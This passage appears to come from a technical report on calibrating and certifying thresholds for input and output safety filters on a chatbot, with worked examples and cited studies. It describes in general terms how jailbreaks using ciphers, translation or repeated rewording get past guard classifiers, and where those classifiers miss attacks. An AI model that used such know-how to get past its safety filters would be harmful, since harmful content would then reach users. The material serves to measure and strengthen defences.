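The standard measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester groups items by how confident the filter was in its own verdict. With the customary cutoff of 0.5, a score of 0.9 means "harmful" with 90% confidence, and a score of 0.1 means "harmless" with 90% confidence. In each group, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size:

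ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here group k contains n_k of the N items. Suppose a filter judges 1,000 responses:

| Average confidence | Responses | Correct verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 60% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.09. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 0.10 as poor.

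A low ECE is weak evidence that a filter will work at a strict cutoff. Suppose a filter gives 9,900 of 10,000 responses a score of 0.001, although 1% of them are harmful, and gives the other 100 a score of 0.80, which matches their 80% rate of harm. Its ECE is only about 0.009. But if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false block, the cutoff should be 0.005. The filter then passes all 9,900 low-scoring responses, although it should block them because their 1% rate of harm is above the cutoff.

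A filter could reach an ECE of zero by giving every item the base rate as its score, but those scores wouldn't help tell items apart. Messoudi and Mansar found something close to this with Kev, a small open model. Before they fine-tuned it, its lowest ECE, 0.051, was on a task where it ranked items only slightly better than chance.

### When harm is rarer than in the test set

A change in the base rate breaks a filter's calibration. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and a filter scores each item either 0.9 or 0.1. Of the items that score 0.9, 90% are harmful, and of those that score 0.1, 10% are. The filter is then used on traffic where 1 item in 100 is harmful. Out of 10,000 items, 90 harmful and 990 harmless ones now score 0.9, so a score of 0.9 means an 8.3% chance that the item is harmful. A score of 0.1 means a chance of about 0.1%.

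Elkan's formula for converting probabilities to a new base rate, often called a prior correction, repairs this by rescaling the odds:

corrected odds = score / (1 − score) × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_test / (1 − π_test)]

In the example, the odds are 9 for the score of 0.9, 1 for the test set and 1/99 for the new traffic. The corrected odds are 9/99, or a probability of 8.3%, which matches the count.

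The input and output filters need separate corrections because harm is rarer among responses than among prompts. In the earlier running example, 1 prompt in 1,000 was harmful but only about 1 response in 17,000. If both filters were calibrated on balanced test sets, their scores would mean the following:

| Score on a balanced test set | Chance that the prompt is harmful | Chance that the response is harmful |
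|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 6% |

The cutoffs in that example were 4.8% for prompts and 0.1% for responses, so both filters should pass an item that scores 0.9 and block one that scores 0.99.

The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate, and a tenfold error in that estimate changes the odds tenfold. An operator who buys a filter may not know what mix of items its developer calibrated it on, and would then have to check the scores against their own labelled data.

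The usual ECE can miss the problem entirely. In the two-score example, the filter is 90% confident in every verdict, and 90% of its verdicts are still correct after the base rate changes. The ECE stays at zero because the nearly perfect "harmless" verdicts offset the many wrong "harmful" ones. Grouping the items by harm score instead of by confidence gives an error of about 0.18. An operator who plans to set a cutoff on the probability of harm should use this second version.

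In other cases, a change in base rate changes the usual ECE a lot. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as filters on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. It flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.127 overall, 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. If nearly all traffic were harmless and resembled Hu's harmless items, Llama's ECE would approach 0.73 and OLMo's 0.06. OLMo would then look very well calibrated, even though it missed 54% of the harmful items in the test.

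### How far off real filters are

Messoudi and Mansar measured how much calibration varies between tasks. They tested Jev, which returns a probability for a question the developer writes, and Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard model.

| Test set | What the model had to detect | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Harmful prompts | 0.034 | 0.085 |
| Aegis | Harmful prompts | 0.183 | 0.277 |
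| S-Labs | Prompts that try to hijack a model | 0.185 | 0.474 |
| ATBench | Unsafe behaviour by AI agents | 0.076 | not tested |
| SciDocs | Relevant documents | 0.290 | not tested |

Jev's error was more than eight times as large on SciDocs as on WildGuardMix, but SciDocs is unrelated to safety. Even between the two sets of harmful prompts, the error was more than five times as large on one as on the other.

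The S-Labs result shows that miscalibrated scores can let through far more harmful items than a cutoff suggests. If scores are calibrated, a cutoff of 0.15 guarantees that on average no more than 15% of the items that pass are harmful. With Qwen3Guard, 47.8% of the prompts that passed were attacks, which means that about nine in ten attacks scored below 0.15. Its scores nevertheless ranked attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.968. When Messoudi and Mansar instead chose a cutoff from labelled examples, using a method with a statistical guarantee, attacks fell to 13.5% of the prompts that passed, and 93% of harmless prompts still got through.

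*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual cutoff of 0.5 was too high on its data. The benchmark has 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, checked by native speakers. The guard models ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B had their highest F1 at a cutoff of around 0.1. Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a filter, performed about the same at every cutoff.

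F1 peaks at a cutoff of just 0.1, which suggests that the two guard models' scores understate the risk. For calibrated scores, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1, so a peak at 0.1 would mean a best F1 of 0.2. Both models rank harmful content far too well for their best F1 to be that low. If it were 0.8, an item scored 0.1 would be harmful about 40% of the time.

A 40% chance of harm on a balanced test set corresponds to about 0.07% where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. If passing a harmful item is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should pass an item with that 0.07% chance. So although the peak shows an error in the scores, it is no reason to set the cutoff to 0.1 on a public chatbot. The right cutoff still depends on the traffic and on how bad each kind of error is.

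The benchmark also includes "sensitive" items, which are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. A calibrated filter should give many of them middling scores, but the three models mostly scored them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Moving a cutoff within a range such as 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore change few decisions on these items, even though they are the ones an operator might want to adjust it for.

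### Prompts compared with responses

Tasawong and colleagues plotted prompt and response classification separately, but their discussion gives one figure, around 0.1, without distinguishing the two tasks. It therefore offers no evidence that the best cutoffs differ.

Liu and colleagues compare the two tasks more directly, testing nine guard models on twelve datasets. Six of the models could judge both prompts and responses. Four of those six had a higher average ECE on responses, but the average across all six was only slightly higher, at 22% for responses and 21% for prompts. The datasets also differ between the tasks. On WildGuardMix, which has both prompts and responses, four of the six had a lower ECE on responses. Llama-Guard3's ECE, for example, was 20.5% on prompts and 11.1% on responses. The choice of dataset seems to affect calibration more than whether the filter reads prompts or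 responses.

On a set of jailbreak prompts and the responses they produced, however, calibration error was generally higher for the prompts. WildGuard, one of the best guard models tested, had an F1 of 92.8% on the prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that attacks shift prompts further from the training data than they shift responses. If so, a cutoff calibrated on ordinary traffic will be less reliable at the input than at the output during an attack.

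The output filter's calibration depends on which model wrote the response. On the same set, Llama-Guard's error was 10.5% for answers by Llama2 and 49.4% for answers by Solar. An operator who switches chatbot models should therefore recheck t_out, even if the output filter is unchanged.

A filter that reads the prompt along with the response may also score the prompt rather than the response. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space, Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. The prompt thus influences both the input and output scores, which makes the two filters' errors more likely to overlap.

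Reading the prompt still has benefits. When Tasawong and colleagues hid the prompt from LlamaGuard-3 8B, the share of harmful exchanges in which it recognised the prompt as harmful but judged the response safe rose from 16% to 26%. When a safe prompt led to a harmful response, however, the model misjudged more than 99% of the pairs even with the prompt visible, often calling both the prompt and the response safe. Some of these failures may be due to the labels, since the benchmark counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. But catching harmful answers to innocent prompts is one of the main reasons for having an output filter, so an operator should test for it separately.

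### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfident scores. It divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, called the temperature. The developer fits this number on labelled data. With a temperature of 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.001 becomes 0.09. Hu fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 for six general-purpose models, and their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on held-out items.

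Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores or the verdicts at a cutoff of 0.5. It does change what a cutoff of 0.001 would block, so an operator who uses the cost rule has to scale the scores before applying the cutoff. Temperature scaling cannot replace the prior correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, while the prior correction shifts every score in the same direction. The operator can fit the temperature on the test set and then correct for the base rate.

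Gains like Hu's depend on fitting the temperature to data from the same source as the test data. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small set of prompts and used it everywhere. The average ECE on responses fell for eight of nine models, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures a filter's bias from its score on an empty text and adjusts all other scores to compensate. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six models but raised it on responses for seven of nine, so input and output filters may need different calibration methods.

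Changing a filter's instructions can undo the calibration. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In four of the 12, the model went from making mostly one kind of error to making mostly the other.

### Scores for an unfinished answer

An output filter on streamed text stops at the first score past the threshold, so it in effect acts on the highest score so far. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues first trained each token's score separately, then gradually switched to training the highest score up to that token, which improved performance. Training on the highest score from the start could make learning unstable, because only one token in each response would affect the result.

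The longer a harmless answer is, the more chances the filter has to block it wrongly. Suppose each 100 tokens of harmless text has an independent 0.05% chance of producing a score that passes the threshold. The filter then wrongly blocks 0.05% of 100-token answers, 0.5% of 1,000-token answers and about 2.5% of 5,000-token answers. Real scores for neighbouring stretches of text are similar, so the rate should grow more slowly than this, but it cannot fall as an answer gets longer.

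Running scores include random error, and the highest of many scores is likely to be one that the error pushed up, so a response's length can distort the meaning of the threshold. If every running score were a perfectly calibrated forecast, about one in ten responses that reached 0.1 would turn out to be harmful, whether they reached it at the tenth token or the thousandth. Calibrating the filter on its score for the finished text would hide the distortion. The operator should instead record the highest score that each response reached, and check short and long responses separately.

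A flag can also come too late. In the test mentioned earlier, Sharma and colleagues found that 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts (1.17%) produced harmful text before the cutoff. The system did not block another 330 responses at all. If all 330 were harmful, which they may not have been, the late flags raise the share of harmful responses that reached the user from 3.3% to about 4.5%. The 1.17% is a share of all attempts, including those the input filter stopped, so late flags must be a larger share of the attacks that only the output filter caught.

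An operator who streams responses should therefore count late flags as misses when measuring m_out. A stricter t_out stops some responses earlier and reduces leaks, but it also causes more false blocks on long answers. Holding back each stretch of text until the filter has scored a little further ahead would also reduce leaks, but users would wait longer.

### Confidence, severity and expected cost

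Product settings offer a few levels instead of the scores themselves. Amazon's Bedrock platform rates the confidence that each prompt or response is harmful as none, low, medium or high. According to AWS, a high rating for hate means that the text is likely to be hateful. It doesn't measure how hateful the text is. A filter set to low strength blocks only content rated high. Medium strength also blocks content rated medium, and high strength blocks content rated low as well.

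Developers can set the filter strengths for prompts and responses separately. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, the reference page for configuring the filters in code, lists both values as required, with no default. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes the same choice in the web console. According to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, by the cloud-management vendor Turbot, the console defaults to medium for both prompts and responses in five categories of harm, and to high for attacks in prompts.

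The levels in Microsoft's filters refer to how severe the content is, and they default to medium for both prompts and responses. "Medium" on Amazon's platform refers instead to how sure the classifier is. Google's Gemini API rates the probability of harm.

Expected cost depends on both confidence and severity, so neither measures it alone. The next table uses the invented costs from the previous section: $0.50 for a harmful insult and $50,000 for a harmful response about pathogens, with false blocks costing $1 and $50 respectively.

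| Response | Chance that it is harmful | Expected cost of passing it | Expected cost of blocking it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt insult | 99% | $0.50 | $0.01 | Block |
| Friendly teasing | 30% | $0.15 | $0.70 | Pass |
| Laboratory protocol that might help grow a pathogen | 1% | $500 | $49.50 | Block |
| Textbook account of how viruses spread | 0.01% | $5 | $50 | Pass |

No single confidence cutoff handles all four correctly, because it would have to block the protocol at 1% and allow the teasing at 30%. A cutoff on potential severity also fails, because the protocol and the textbook account could involve equally severe harm, but only the protocol should be blocked.

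Separate settings for each category solve part of the problem. If the responses in a category would all do similar harm, a confidence cutoff for that category works much like the cost rule. On Bedrock, an operator could choose low strength for insults and high strength for misconduct. But a broad category still mixes minor and serious harms, and with three strengths the operator can only roughly match the cutoff.

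Using the same setting for prompts and responses does not give equal protection. If harm is much rarer among responses, those that the classifier rates as harmful with medium confidence may be harmful much less often than prompts with the same rating. Operators have to measure this difference because they can't infer it from the level's name.

Bedrock has an option that makes this possible. Instead of blocking, a filter can record what it detected and let the content through. An operator can run both filters this way on traffic where the risk is acceptable, or on stored conversations, and have people label a sample from each level. Suppose the labels show these shares of harmful content:

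| Classifier's confidence | Prompts that are harmful | Responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 5% |
| Medium | 3% | 0.4% |
| Low | 0.4% | 0.03% |

With the running example's cutoffs of 4.8% for prompts and 0.1% for responses, the input filter should be set to low strength, which blocks only high ratings, and the output filter to medium, which blocks medium ratings too. If only 0.05% of medium-rated responses were harmful, low would be right for both filters. Telling these cases apart takes a lot of labelling. To be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of responses at a given level are harmful, the operator would have to label about 3,000 responses at that level and find none harmful.

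## How thresholds are chosen from data

The cost formulas give the best pair of thresholds only if the operator knows how each filter's error rates change with its threshold. In practice, the operator has a limited number of labelled exchanges and must choose thresholds from the errors counted on them. The operator can try many pairs and keep the pair that does best, or accept only thresholds that pass a statistical test.

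### Trying every pair

Sharma and colleagues chose both thresholds in a single search, using a set of jailbreak attempts and a set of harmless prompts. They made the attempts by applying combinations of known jailbreak techniques, such as ciphers and translation, to ten questions about chemical weapons. They dropped any attempt that could not get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

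They then tried combinations of t_in and t_out and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-block rate of a system without filters
- on single WildChat prompts, the whole system could wrongly refuse at most 5%, including the model's own refusals
- on OR-Bench, the filters could add at most 5 percentage points

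A search like this takes little compute because the operator only has to run each exchange once. With nothing blocked, the operator can record the prompt's score and the highest score that the response reached, then count what each pair of thresholds would have blocked. Testing 100 thresholds for each filter, or 10,000 pairs, requires no further runs of the model.

The next table shows an invented search over nine pairs. A lower cutoff is stricter.

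| t_in | t_out | Jailbreaks caught | Added false blocks, multi-turn | Total false blocks, single-turn | Added false blocks, OR-Bench | Within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 88.0% | 0.15% | 3.5% | 1.5% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 92.8% | 0.25% | 3.7% | 2.2% | Yes |
| **0.9** | **0.5** | **96.0%** | **0.35%** | **4.0%** | **3.5%** | **Yes** |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 91.0% | 0.25% | 3.8% | 3.5% | Yes |
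| 0.7 | 0.7 | 94.6% | 0.35% | 4.0% | 4.2% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 97.0% | 0.45% | 4.3% | 5.5% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 92.5% | 0.50% | 4.5% | 6.5% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 95.5% | 0.60% | 4.7% | 7.2% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 97.5% | 0.70% | 5.0% | 8.5% | No |

The best permitted pair, with an input threshold of 0.9 and an output threshold of 0.5, misses 4.0% of the jailbreaks. The best permitted pair with equal thresholds, both 0.7, misses 5.4% and causes at least as many false blocks on every set.

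As in the earlier examples, the more accurate filter gets the stricter threshold. Lowering t_out from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the output filter's misses by two thirds and raises its false block rate on OR-Bench by 2 points. The same change to the input threshold cuts misses by only three eighths and raises the false block rate by 5 points.

The chosen thresholds also depend on which harmless prompts the operator tests. Without the OR-Bench limit, the search would have picked 0.7 and 0.5, which catch 97.0% of the jailbreaks and stay within both WildChat limits.

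### Where the search can go wrong

A search over many threshold pairs favours those that did well on the test data by chance. Suppose an operator tests each pair on 1,000 harmless conversations and allows at most 5 false blocks, or 0.5%. A pair with a true false-block rate of 0.8% would still meet that limit about one time in five. If the search covers thousands of pairs, some of those that meet the limit on the test data will have true rates above it.

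The remedy is to measure the chosen pair of thresholds again on new data. Sharma and colleagues did this with 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot and found that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Their jailbreak test is less clearly separate from the data used to choose the thresholds. The refusal rate of more than 95% comes from 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. But they describe these attempts as a subset of their jailbreak dataset, which they also used to choose the thresholds. If they included these attempts when choosing the thresholds, the reported rate is optimistic, though probably only slightly, because they tuned only two numbers.

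The chosen thresholds depend on the mix of attacks in the jailbreak set. Researchers decide how many ciphers and how many translations to include, and real attackers may use them in very different proportions. The search will favour whichever filter is better at catching the attacks that researchers included most.

A limit on false blocks across average traffic can also hide a high rate of false blocks for a small group. In WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% of queries and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. An operator who wants to protect chemists from false blocks should add a separate limit for chemistry questions to the threshold search.

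### Certifying a threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing settings with a statistical guarantee. For each possible setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above a limit. The operator may use a setting only if the data make that hypothesis implausible.

Each test has some chance of passing a bad setting, so testing many settings makes it more likely that at least one bad setting passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for independent tests. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad setting, the chance that at least one of 20 bad settings passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

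The Bonferroni correction fixes this by requiring each of the 20 settings to pass at 0.5% instead of 10%. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the stricter level. The operator puts the settings in order before looking at the data, usually from safest to riskiest, then tests each one at the full 10% and stops at the first failure. To pass any bad setting, they would have to pass the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

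Messoudi and Mansar apply this method to the cutoff of a single filter. Their error rate is the share of allowed items that are harmful, known as the false omission rate. For each cutoff, they count the allowed items, N, and the harmful ones among them, K. They then calculate how likely it would be to see K or fewer harmful items if the true rate were exactly at the limit, α:

p = P(Binomial(N, α) ≤ K)

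If p is 10% or less, the cutoff passes and the next, looser one is tested. The table below shows an invented example with this limit.

| Cutoff | Allowed items | Harmful among them | Observed rate | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.4% | Passes |
| 0.10 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 2.4% | Passes |
| 0.15 | 120 | 8 | 6.7% | 14% | Fails, so testing stops |
| 0.20 | | | | | Not tested |

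The operator uses 0.10, the loosest cutoff that passed. At 0.15, the observed rate is also below the limit, but 120 items are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%.

### How often simpler rules failed

Messoudi and Mansar compared this method with two simpler rules. One sets the cutoff equal to the limit, which would work if the scores were calibrated. The other picks the cutoff with the fewest false blocks among those whose observed rate of harm is within the limit. They tested six limits, from 5% to 50%, on each of 47 model-dataset combinations, for a total of 282 settings. Four of the six datasets concerned moderation or safety, and the other two document relevance.

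| Rule | Settings with a measurable result | Exceeded the limit on test data | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff equal to the limit | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Observed rate within the limit | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

Relying on the observed rate fails about half the time. The rule picks a cutoff whose observed rate is as close to the limit as possible, so the rate on new data is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

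The percentages make Learn Then Test look somewhat better than it is, because it found no acceptable cutoff in 129 of the 282 settings, and these were probably the harder ones. But across all 282 settings, it exceeded the limit in only 4%, compared with 37% and 38% for the simpler rules.

Messoudi and Mansar's method blocks everything when no cutoff is acceptable. A public chatbot can't do that, so its operator would have to collect more data, raise the limit or improve the filter. Improving the filter can help a lot. Fine-tuning one small model increased the number of settings with an acceptable cutoff from 13 to 31 out of 36.

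Testing can also justify a looser cutoff. In one example on WildGuardMix, the limit was that at most 15% of allowed prompts could be harmful. Setting the Jev model's cutoff to 15% let through only 69% of harmless prompts. The cutoff from Learn Then Test let through 97% of them, and 12.8% of the allowed prompts were harmful, which is within the limit.

### Why a cap on misses suits rare harm

A limit on the share of allowed items that are harmful is a weak constraint when harm is rare, because a system that allows everything can meet it. For example, if 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, a system that allows everything meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

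When a filter blocks few harmless items, the share of allowed items that are harmful is roughly the base rate times the miss rate (π × m). At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator who wants to miss no more than 10% of harmful requests would need to limit that share to 1 in 100,000. If a wave of attacks raised the base rate to 1 in 100, the same filter, with an unchanged miss rate, would let through 1 harmful item per 1,000 allowed.

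Capping the miss rate directly is often better. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, do this for filters that have no adjustable score. Their filter is a general-purpose language model instructed to answer "block" or "allow", so they choose between versions of the instructions instead of between cutoffs, but the same test works for both.

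In one study, researchers used 20% of their data to write candidate instructions, 60% to test them and 20% for a final check. For each candidate, they counted the attacks it missed and calculated the highest plausible miss rate. They kept the candidates for which this rate was below the cap and, from those, chose the one that allowed the most harmless items.

This procedure found acceptable instructions in eight of the 12 settings used to test filters against prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). A second procedure, which used the test results to guide further rewriting, found acceptable instructions in all 12. Every accepted version stayed within its cap in the final check. On 50 random splits of one dataset, with a cap of 20%, the second procedure accepted a version in 49, and all 49 stayed within the cap.

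Instructions certified to keep the miss rate under a cap can still block too many harmless items. Under a 10% cap, the second procedure picked instructions that missed 2% of attacks on one dataset but allowed only 58% of harmless items. The simpler procedure found instructions that missed 6% and allowed 84%. The operator should therefore compare false blocks among all the candidates that meet the cap, and look for more candidates if they are all too strict.

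### How many examples a certificate needs

Even if an operator finds no errors at all, a small sample cannot rule out a low error rate. Messoudi and Mansar give the smallest sample that can certify a limit α when the permitted chance of a wrong certificate is δ:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 90% confidence, δ is 0.1, which gives the first column of numbers below. The second follows from the same binomial test.

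| Limit to certify | Sample needed if no errors appear | Sample needed if one appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 390 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 39,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,000 | 390,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good filter can still fail. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 2,300 has only about a one in three chance of containing no errors.

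A limit on harm among allowed items requires a sample of allowed items, nearly all of which are harmless. At one minute each, labelling 230,000 items would take about two years of full-time work. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If the labellers wrongly marked 1 harmless item in 10,000 as harmful, they would report 23 harmful items in a sample that had none, and the filter would fail the test.

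An operator can test a cap on the miss rate using harmful examples written by testers. If 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, a 10% cap on the miss rate is equivalent to requiring that at most 1 in 100,000 allowed items be harmful. To certify the 10% cap, the operator needs 22 harmful examples with no misses, or 100 with at most five, instead of 230,000 allowed items. But the operator has to assume that the written examples resemble real harmful requests, and needs a separate estimate of the base rate to work out how much harm gets through.

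Testing several candidates increases the number of examples needed. With the Bonferroni correction, certifying the best of nine pairs takes nearly twice as many examples as certifying one pair, and certifying the best of 10,000 takes five times as many. In one of Jawad and colleagues' datasets, with 149 attacks in the test set and 20 candidates, even a candidate that caught every attack could only be certified to miss less than about 3.5% of attacks.

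The examples also have to be independent. Thousands of jailbreak attempts about the same ten questions give good evidence about those questions but much weaker evidence about any others.

Ordinary traffic cannot provide the evidence needed to set thresholds for rare and catastrophic harm. If one exchange in a million involves dangerous help with a pathogen, labelling 2.3 million allowed exchanges and finding none would show only that such exchanges are no more common than they would be without a filter. The only practical test is to measure the miss rate on expert-written attacks and check whether a single jailbreak causes most of the misses.

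### Attackers are not random draws

All these guarantees assume that future items come from the same distribution as the test items. An attacker breaks that assumption by trying one wording after another until one gets through. If a filter misses 1% of attempts at random, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Jawad and colleagues tested this with 30 attacks and up to 100 variants of each, and counted a miss if the filter allowed any variant. Two sets of instructions that other methods had optimised for average accuracy missed 80% of the attacks, one of them within 40 variants. The instructions certified for a 10% cap missed no more than 7%, or two attacks, but with only 30 attacks tested, the true rate could be as high as about 17%. These instructions also blocked 42% of harmless items in the main test, which probably explains part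 of their resistance. Jawad and colleagues stress that their guarantee does not cover this kind of attack.

A cutoff that catches every known attack can still miss new ones. Kezins and colleagues set the cutoff for each of their three toxicity classifiers at the lowest score any harmful test item received. The test set had 100 harmful items, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 90% confidence, even if those items were a random sample.

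The researchers also searched mathematically for gaps in what the classifiers catch. They drew a box around each classifier's internal representations of 10,000 harmful texts and checked whether any point inside would score below the cutoff. All three classifiers had such points, even at the cautious cutoff. This is weaker evidence than an actual attack, because the researchers could not convert the points back into text, and some may not correspond to any text. But it shows that a classifier can catch every known example and still have gaps between them.

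A certified miss rate describes a filter's performance on a fixed set of attacks. Operators can use it to compare thresholds and to notice when a system gets worse. To find out how well the system resists a determined attacker, testers have to attack it repeatedly and record how many attempts they need to succeed.

### A procedure for two filters

An operator can combine the search with a statistical test in six steps.

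1. Collect harmless exchanges from real traffic, with extra examples from fields such as chemistry and security, and collect harmful requests that include jailbreaks. Run all of them with nothing blocked. Record both filters' scores, and have people label whether each response is harmful.

2. Split the exchanges into a tuning set and a verification set. All variants of one attack should go into the same set, because otherwise the verification set will contain near copies of attacks that influenced the thresholds.

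3. On the tuning set, try pairs of thresholds. If the operator has estimates of C_H, C_B and π, they can pick the pair with the lowest expected cost. Otherwise, they can cap false blocks for the whole system and pick the pair that lets through the least harm. It helps to keep two or three good pairs in case the best one fails verification, and to fix the order in which to test them.

4. On the verification set, measure the whole pipeline. The two rates that matter are the share of harmful requests that produce a harmful response the user can see, including text shown before a late flag, and the share of harmless exchanges that the system blocks. A pair passes only if it meets the limit on both. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that Learn Then Test can handle several limits and several thresholds at once.

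5. Attack the live system. Stored scores do not reveal mistakes in the software around the filters, such as the error that let users of Sharma and colleagues' early system receive text after a flag.

6. Repeat the measurements when something changes.

Suppose the operator takes the best pair from the invented search, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, and verifies it on 1,000 new jailbreak attempts and 10,000 new harmless conversations. The filters miss 46 attempts, or 4.6%, slightly more than the 4.0% in the search. At 90% confidence, the operator can certify that the miss rate is at most 6%, but not that it is at most 5%. The filters wrongly block 35 harmless conversations, or 0.35%, so the operator can certify that the rate of wrongful blocks is at most 0.5%.

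With just 1,000 harmless conversations, the pair of thresholds would pass only if the filters blocked at most one of them. A pair that actually blocks 0.35% of harmless conversations would pass about 14% of the time. An operator who wants to certify a low false-block rate therefore needs many more harmless examples than harmful ones.

What the operator repeats in the sixth step depends on what changed. After switching to a new chatbot model, the operator has to generate and label the responses again. A new filter, or new instructions for an existing one, requires new scores and a new threshold search. If the users change, for example because a school starts using the product, the operator needs a fresh sample of harmless traffic and a new estimate of the base rate. When a new type of jailbreak is discovered, the operator should put different variants of it in both sets only if some entirely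 different attacks are also held back for verification.

Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping separate tests for particular types of jailbreak, because a new system can look better overall while becoming much worse against one type. The operator should also replace the verification set from time to time. Once the operator adjusts a threshold in response to results on that set, the set has become part of the tuning data, and passing it again is weaker evidence that the thresholds work.

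## What happens to refusals and harmful answers as thresholds move

Sharma and colleagues tuned a prototype filter system for robustness before outsiders attacked it. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Their later system for filtering chemical-weapons content raised the refusal rate there by only 0.38 percentage points and, together with the model's own refusals, still stopped about 95% of jailbreak attempts.

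The researchers changed much more than the thresholds between the two systems, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the prototype's thresholds were far too strict.

### Better thresholds or better classifiers

Sharma and colleagues also describe an intermediate system, which makes the comparison easier to interpret.

| | Prototype | Improved version | Chemical-weapons system |
|---|---|---|---|
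| Harm covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same | Chemical weapons only |
| Model behind the filters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% wrongly refused | 0.38 points more refusals |

The prototype gave strong protection. The 183 active attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

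The improved version stopped at least as many of the attackers' queries as the prototype. Raising the cutoff on the same classifier never catches more queries, so looser thresholds alone could not have produced this result, and at least part of the gain must come from better classifiers. However, the attackers wrote their queries against the prototype and might have found other weaknesses in its successor.

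For the chemical-weapons system, the researchers used more training data, more ways of disguising harmful requests and a written list of harmless topics. They also narrowed the definition of harm, which leaves fewer harmless subjects that a filter could mistake for harmful ones. In a separate test, adding examples based on the list of harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%. Nobody has published how much each change contributed, so the fall from 44% to 0.38 points can't be used to estimate the effect of changing thresholds.

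Retraining can also greatly reduce false blocks in an input filter. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested a filter on Chinese legal and compliance questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. Before retraining, it wrongly blocked 85 of 238 legitimate questions (36%). Afterwards, it blocked only one of them and missed only 6 of 369 prompts that broke the rules. The specialised training lowered the filter's accuracy on a general safety test from 60% to 57%, until Chen mixed more general examples back in.

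An operator who finds no acceptable pair of thresholds should therefore consider improving the classifier before accepting more of either error.

### Where the extra refusals fell

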